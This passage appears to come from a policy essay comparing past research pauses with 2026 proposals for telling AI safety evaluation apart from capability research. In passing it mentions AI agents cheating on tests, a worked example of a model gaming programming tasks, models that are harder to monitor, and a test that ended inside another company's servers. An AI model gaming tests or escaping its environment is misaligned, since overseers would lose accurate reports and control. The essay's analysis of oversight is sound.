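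Other work fell outside the pause. The government had stopped only its own funding, so a private laboratory could continue. And in 2016 NIH decided that a project it funded in Wuhan, China, could make hybrid bat coronaviruses, because it didn't expect them to be more dangerous. It told the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew much faster than the original virus. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that one hybrid had unexpectedly made mice sicker than the original did. A rule based on what researchers expect can't reliably stop experiments with surprising results. NIH also said that EcoHealth Alliance, which ran the project, had failed to report the result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. According to NIH, the project's viruses were too different from the one that causes covid-19 to have been its source.

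HHS had planned a 12-month review, but the pause lasted 38 months. Feedstuffs' *NIH lifts funding pause on gain-of-function research* reported its end in December 2017. A new framework required an HHS panel to review certain proposals before NIH could fund them. It exempted surveillance and vaccine production, which would have spared Schultz-Cherry's flu monitoring. But it still judged proposals by what a researcher could reasonably anticipate, and the GAO complained in 2023 that nobody had defined that standard. Only a handful of projects reached the panel.

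The government had prepared a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. His order covers far more organisms than the 2014 pause, which applied to three kinds of virus. Its definition of dangerous research also includes making a microbe resistant to useful treatments, which researchers sometimes do to learn how a drug might fail. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

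### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They often grew this recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

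Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but scientists largely kept to it. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that some thought it covered more than it did. A British bacteriologist thought it banned research he had done for years, partly because the journal *Nature* had dropped a word from the text.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with precautions. They would match laboratory security to the estimated risk and use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976, NIH turned the agreement into detailed guidelines with four levels of laboratory security, and it could withdraw funding from researchers who broke them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant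 DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories to comply, while the Congressional Research Service (1982) describes most of industry as complying voluntarily.

Breaches occurred even in universities. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH's advisers had provisionally approved but its director had not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified carrier, and helped announce a celebrated result in May. He may still have gained from the breach, because he had already learned that the experiment could work.

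The moratorium's biggest problem was that it stopped the experiments that could show whether it was needed. Fredrickson notes that scientists at Asilomar knew too little to judge the hazards, and could only learn more from the experiments they were restricting. *Trust in Science* adds that research was hard to separate from use, because anyone who studies modified microbes has to make them, and they can escape and multiply.

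Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH tested one of the worst fears directly. With colleagues, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, then exposed animals to the bacteria. The guidelines required the most secure kind of laboratory for this work. Time's *Doomsday* described one of the first such laboratories, a sealed trailer behind barbed wire where people would handle material through gloves built into closed cabinets. It was due to open in the summer of 1977, three years after the moratorium began.

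The team also needed to know how easily polyoma DNA infects an animal without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports that bare DNA injected into mice was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting them than the whole virus. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect a mouse on average, but mice that ate micrograms of the DNA didn't become infected. Injection was therefore a sensitive test for working viral DNA, while feeding was closer to what might happen if someone accidentally swallowed the bacteria.

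The main experiments, published in 1979, found that the viral DNA was far less infectious in bacteria than in the virus itself. Some of the recombinant material did cause infections when the team injected it. Susan Wright, a historian of science, has criticised how scientists chose and reported the risk tests. According to Grist, she found a transcript of a planning meeting where they said they wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment". One of them conceded that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but thought it politically unwise. Grist also reports that some animals developed tumours. The team published a paper on tumours in hamsters in *Science* in September 1979, so Grist seems to be wrong that these results never appeared in a major journal. But the transcript is troubling, because the rules were holding up these scientists' own work and they were choosing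 the tests that might get the rules relaxed.

Revised NIH guidelines took effect in January 1979, before the results appeared in print, and made experiments with *E. coli* much easier. The National Library of Medicine explains that no such experiment had caused harm, and by 1978 American laboratories had completed more than 250 studies involving recombinant DNA. Much of the reassurance therefore came from ordinary research that the rules had allowed to continue. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months, which would have been much harder if Congress had passed one of the dozen bills it considered on the subject.

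### Medicines

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA won't approve it without evidence from tests on people. Investigational status lets doctors give an unapproved drug to people in a trial. The company first sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and plan for the trial, then waits 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and participants have to consent. The company still can't put the drug on the market or advertise it as safe or effective.

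This distinction is between testing a drug and selling it, so it doesn't stop anyone from developing drugs. Doctors can legally give a pill being tested to patients in the trial, but not to other patients.

An earlier version of the exemption was easy to abuse. A 1938 law let companies send unapproved drugs to qualified experts for investigation without asking the FDA. Around 1960, the company Merrell supplied thalidomide, an unapproved sedative, to more than 1,200 American doctors, who gave it to nearly 20,000 patients. Many of the doctors kept poor records, and the distribution served largely to prepare the market for the drug. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and the FDA began to require advance notice and proper records for investigational drugs.

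The modern rule permits safety testing, but keeping a drug off the market also delays what doctors would learn from wide use. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people includes at least one case is

1 − 0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

Such a trial will probably miss the side effect, and doctors may discover it only after the drug goes on sale. Regulators accept this because a drug sold without a trial could harm many more people before anyone noticed.

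### What made these lines workable, and what AI has

The nuclear limit depended on a physical quantity that separated the safety question from the main design question. The closest thing in AI is computing power, which inspectors can measure, but nobody has found an amount that is enough to reveal a danger but too little to improve a model. Fine-tuning can improve a model with very little of it, and some of the cyber skills that AISI tested for appeared only when models could use a large number of tokens.

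Drug trials benefit from a fixed product, because giving someone a pill doesn't make the drug stronger. This is only partly true of AI. A tester can confirm that the file containing a finished model's weights is the same before and after a test. But a scaffold can make the same weights more capable, and a tester who fine-tunes the model changes the weights. AI tests can also produce training material for the next model.

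Drug regulations make particular people responsible for a trial, and the FDA can bar an investigator who breaks the rules. Recombinant DNA research relied on approved laboratories for its riskiest experiments. AI has capable outside testers, including METR and AISI, but they work largely by agreement with developers rather than under a licence that a regulator could withdraw. Much of the testing also happens inside the companies that build the models.

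Officials have also reviewed individual projects in advance. Eisenhower approved the hydronuclear experiments, NIH went through its list of virus projects, and the FDA examines each trial plan. Companies can review their own AI experiments, but no outside authority routinely reviews them before they begin. There are also far more experiments to review. NIH had trouble classifying 18 virus projects, whereas Anthropic's study of its own automation drew on about 15,000 tasks from a single month. AI work also moves faster. A reviewer who took the 30 days that the FDA has for a drug trial would reach a first decision only after Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for a new model had ended.

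## How could a rule tell the two apart?

A rule can separate capability research from safety evaluation by the purpose of the work, its scale, its stage, its result, or who does it. The legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 draws on all of these. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe its five principles:

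- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would test the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones.
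- The government could block training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Amodei also suggested a possible limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei prefers blocking models that lack safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to build safer ones.

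Amodei calls this an early outline, and it was not yet law at the start of December 2026. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

### By purpose

Anthropic's own waiting period keeps a new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days but exempts safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he believes even a short wait stops a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. He said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

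Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every four months, or about 122 days. Its capability researchers could use the newest model for 108 of those days with a 14-day wait, or 32 with a 90-day wait. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter rule that would let companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. At the same release rate, the researchers would always be two or three generations behind. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even 60 to 90 days is too short, and that he told TechCrunch nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

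To enforce any of these waits, someone has to check what people used the model for. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, partly because the company knows more than the auditor and partly because "most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities".

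The exemption can fail without anyone lying. Suppose that on a new model's third day, a safety team uses it to write a program that catches AI agents cheating on tests. The exemption covers this work. A month later, the training team uses the program to clean up the scoring in its training environments, and the next model learns faster as a result.

AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if it proved too complicated or too easy to game. Its other idea is to require publication instead of classifying the research. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share for capability research would supply all the computing power, but its competitors would benefit too. An auditor would mostly need to check that the company had published the work.

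A company that has to publish its code won't want to run safety experiments on its secret production systems, though, so it may learn less about the models it actually sells. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve redactions case by case. It would start with a minimum of about 5% of computing power, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it on capabilities. The minimum could rise to about 25% if the arrangement seemed to produce more safety than capability progress.

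### By scale

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

Under the Act, the threshold determines which developers have to do safety evaluation. It doesn't stop anyone from training a larger model. But a legislature could use the same threshold to restrict capability research, by requiring permission for any training run above it.

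Inspectors can estimate the count from the chips. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds, the total is

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 10^25.

The inspector doesn't have to ask why the company ran them. Purpose still matters in borderline cases, because the Act's preamble counts computing for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as fine-tuning and making synthetic data.

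A limit on large runs misses small experiments. If a developer trained a thousand separate models with 10^22 operations each, it would use as much computation as one run at the threshold, but the limit would cover none of them. Developers use small experiments like these to find better training methods. The limit also misses most of the fine-tuning and scaffolding that improve a model after its main training.

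Anthropic drew a line of this kind when it delayed its next large training run. It moved pretraining, the long first phase of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, but could still run smaller experiments. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. According to InfoCom, dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

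(The delay is easy to confuse with two others. Johnson describes the six weeks as a postponed release, but Amodei wrote that they applied to pretraining. Anthropic had separately held back some releases until it improved its misuse classifiers, and had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it went on testing.)

Small experiments could offset part of such a delay. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Six weeks of that progress would cut the computing power needed for the postponed run by about 12%, so Anthropic could train a somewhat better model in January than it could have in November with the same chips. Whether that matters depends on what the delay is for, since the security team would still get six weeks.

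### By stage

The AI Act also generally exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer sells it or puts it into service, as well as models built and used solely for scientific research. The exemption for early testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. It isn't obvious how to classify a test that starts in a sealed environment and ends inside another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July. A code of practice for the largest models partly fills the gap before release, because companies that sign it agree to assess risks during development as well.

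EU legislators postponed some of the Act in 2026. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) describes a delay to December 2027, but that delay applies to high-risk uses of AI, which the Act treats separately from large general-purpose models.

Release is a convenient stage to regulate because it is public. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded American standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. Companies would submit frontier models for voluntary review before release, and passing the review would later become a condition of selling them. Observer reports that Hassabis was reacting to improvised government action the month before, when the US Commerce Department suspended access to two Anthropic models for about three weeks.

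The worst incidents of 2026 involved models that nobody had released. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the law should therefore cover development itself, and that policymakers should oversee scientific protocols for AI experiments. Sam Altman similarly criticized the companies' own safety policies in September for focusing on the deployment of finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument for why the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

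Amodei's position moved the same way over the year. In June he wanted the government to require tests before release and to be able to block dangerous models, but only for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that would speed up the others. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) notes that he compared this to the rules for cars, aircraft and medicines. By November he wanted risk assessments to cover internal training and use too.

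A rule that applies at release restricts neither capability research nor testing until there is a product to sell. A rule that applies earlier, to experiments, covers both, including safety tests that could go wrong. This is a reasonable response to the summer's incidents, but it abandons the assumption that evaluation is the harmless activity. Internal use is also much harder to observe than a release, so a regulator would depend on company records, whistleblowers or on-site evaluators.

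### By result

A rule can ignore what researchers do and limit how capable the resulting model may be. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such limits on 22 November. Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that:

- there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the limits can rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve;
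- a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before going past each of a series of capability thresholds.

Under this proposal, companies can do capability research without restriction below the threshold. Above it, they have to do enough safety work to earn permission to do it, so nobody has to classify individual projects. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the requirement to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

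OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity. To calculate it, one gives a model a text and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. If the probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

A model's perplexity depends on how the company's software cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each assigning it a probability of 2^−200. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 2^(200/100) = 4 and 2^(200/200) = 2. Companies could solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

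Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI has begun publishing its perplexity figures, but that they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The article also notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The essay relies on shared standards between companies and gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants a law. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

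OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain capability or computing threshold. It also raised the possibility of capping the annual growth of frontier capability.

A company that sets its own thresholds can rewrite them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic's policy by then contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed its system in October 2024.

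AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk instead of capability. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. Its example is an average of about 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently for a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99^36 ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

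AI Futures Project concedes that a 1% risk limit is enormously high compared with aviation, where the American regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, but it fears that even 1% may be hard to achieve. Unlike a capability limit, a risk limit rewards a company for choosing a safer design. But it requires assessors to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, while the company presses them for a low estimate.

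### By who does the work

During a halt, a government could let licensed testers, its own institutes and embedded evaluators keep working while the developers stop. This is easy to enforce if the testers have what they need, but so far developers have decided what to give them.

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually get black-box access: they can send a model questions and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. They often get days rather than weeks. The evaluators AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it. An outsider who wants to fine-tune a model to bring out a dangerous skill needs white-box access, the deepest kind. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access for models that show a large jump in capability or whose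 release depends on the results.

METR has the best terms so far. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covered, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

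Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that evaluators can't see the architecture because they may also work for competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share it when a risk question really requires it. Even METR's other researchers who work with Anthropic can't see the team's material.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of the three tiers CNA describes. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Johnson, however, lists SecureBio and Accenture alongside METR as having employee-like access, which doesn't fit these terms. Anthropic also chooses which evaluators get access. thezvi concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been entirely fulfilled in practice, because even well-meaning companies have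 intellectual property to hide.

The team is also small. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people can still answer a well-chosen question, as METR's November finding about Anthropic's faster progress showed, but checking every project for disguised capability work would take far more people.

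### Six activities under five lines

None of these rules or proposals goes through particular kinds of work one by one, so the classifications below are judgements. They assume a simple version of each line:

- Purpose: the new model may do safety work but not capability research, as in Anthropic's waiting period.
- Scale: only training runs above 10^25 operations are restricted.
- Stage: only models on sale or in service are restricted, roughly as in the AI Act.
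- Result: no model may pass a set capability limit.
- Who: only licensed outside testers may continue.

| Activity | Purpose | Scale | Stage | Result | Who |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for elicitation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the copy stays internal | Restricted if the copy passes the limit | Allowed, with white-box access |
| Building a scored cyber task | Allowed for a test, restricted for training | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until someone trains on it | Allowed |
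| Small scaling experiment | Restricted, unless it is to forecast a risk | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |
| Interpretability | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with white-box access |
| Fixing a model's cheating on tests | Allowed as alignment work | Allowed unless it needs a very large run | Allowed until release | Depends on how scores change | Restricted |
| Cheaper inference | Restricted | Allowed | Restricted if the model is on sale | Allowed under a perplexity limit | Restricted |

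Interpretability causes the least trouble. It gets through under every line, provided that outside testers can see inside the model.

The lines differ most in how they treat small scaling experiments. A developer that trains ten small models to find the best mix of data is doing capability research, but only the lines drawn by purpose and by who does the work would stop it. The line drawn by purpose is unreliable even here, because the same ten models could also show how a dangerous skill grows with size, and the developer could honestly give either reason for training them.

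When a developer stops a model from cheating, the test scores can mislead a regulator. Suppose a model passes 60% of a set of programming tasks but cheats on a sixth of those it passes, so its real success rate is 50%. The developer removes the cheating and retrains the model on tasks that it can now pass only by solving them. It ends up solving 55%. The measured score has fallen from 60% to 55%, while the model's real ability has risen from 50% to 55%. Under a rule based on results, the model would count as less capable, and under a rule based on purpose, the retraining would count as safety work, even though the model had become better at programming.

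Engineering work that makes inference cheaper can increase what a model can do, even if its weights don't change. If a company halves the cost of running a model, it can give the model twice as many tokens for the same money, and larger token budgets raised success on AISI's cyber tasks. A perplexity limit would not prevent this. Even the strictest option in AI Futures Project, in which companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, would let engineers keep improving inference by hand. Cheaper inference also makes it cheaper to have one model monitor another, so banning this work would sacrifice some safety.

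A rule that covers elicitation could punish careful testing. If a capability limit counts the fine-tuned copy, a company that tests thoroughly may exceed it while one that makes little effort stays under. A limit based on test results therefore has to specify how much effort testers must make, and preferably let someone other than the developer do the testing.

Lawmakers could combine a size threshold with a test of purpose. A rule that restricts work only when it is both large and aimed at capabilities is fairly easy to enforce, but it misses small capability experiments. Restricting work that meets either condition would catch those experiments, but auditors would have to judge the purpose of thousands of small jobs.

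### Relabelling and capture

The most common objection to an exemption is that companies will call capability work safety work. thezvi has the same worry about required risk reports, and can't see how to specify one that a determined company couldn't game. He gives the example of Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. A company can therefore prepare one document for the law and another "for real". The example shows how a company can meet a legal duty without changing how it works, though it isn't evidence that companies relabel capability work.

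Relabelling matters more when the restriction is strict, so a strict slowdown needs a much tighter exemption for safety research than a mild one does. AI Futures Project models a rule that leaves companies 5% of their computing power for capability research and requires 25% for published safety research. It assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would, which doubles the effective amount of capability research from 5% to 10%. If the rule had left companies 30% for capability research, the same extra 5% would have increased the effective amount by only a sixth.

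Another objection is that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that audits and embedded evaluators require legal and compliance staff that frontier companies can afford and smaller developers can't. It also says the remedies proposed in September ignored the engineering failures behind the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's later proposal to assess the risks of internal use partly addresses this second criticism. Applying the rules only above a high threshold would address the cost to smaller developers, and in 2023 OpenAI wanted to exempt models below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits.

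Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doesn't trust Anthropic to support them. He said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. In November, Amodei said that a federal law should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further. As an easy test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Westover and Sheffield warn that without a reliable way to predict a model's dangers, case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports.

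### A broad ban or a full halt

One way to prevent relabelling is to have no exemption. The simplest option AI Futures Project describes is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors would then have no research to classify, but safety research that needs the company's computers would stop too. AI Futures Project would like to add a minimum for safety research, but auditors would then have to classify research again.

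*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research declines when capability research stops. It says that before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and produced mostly theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. This is a fair argument against stopping capability research in 2019. Researchers now have capable models to study, but a ban without an exemption would prohibit them from running those models.

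Some politicians want to go further than slowing down. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Casar promoted the bill again in response to the outline Amodei published in November. Sanders compared slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. Amodei opposes a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely.

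Supporters of a ban avoid some of the classification problem because they don't mind if harmless capability research stops too, but they still need two of the lines. A permanent ban on superintelligence is a line by result, so somebody has to test models for how close they are to superintelligence, with as much elicitation as any other capability test. A pause on "advanced AI development" needs a definition of development, and inspectors would have to decide whether a company violates the pause when it fine-tunes an existing model to look for dangerous skills.
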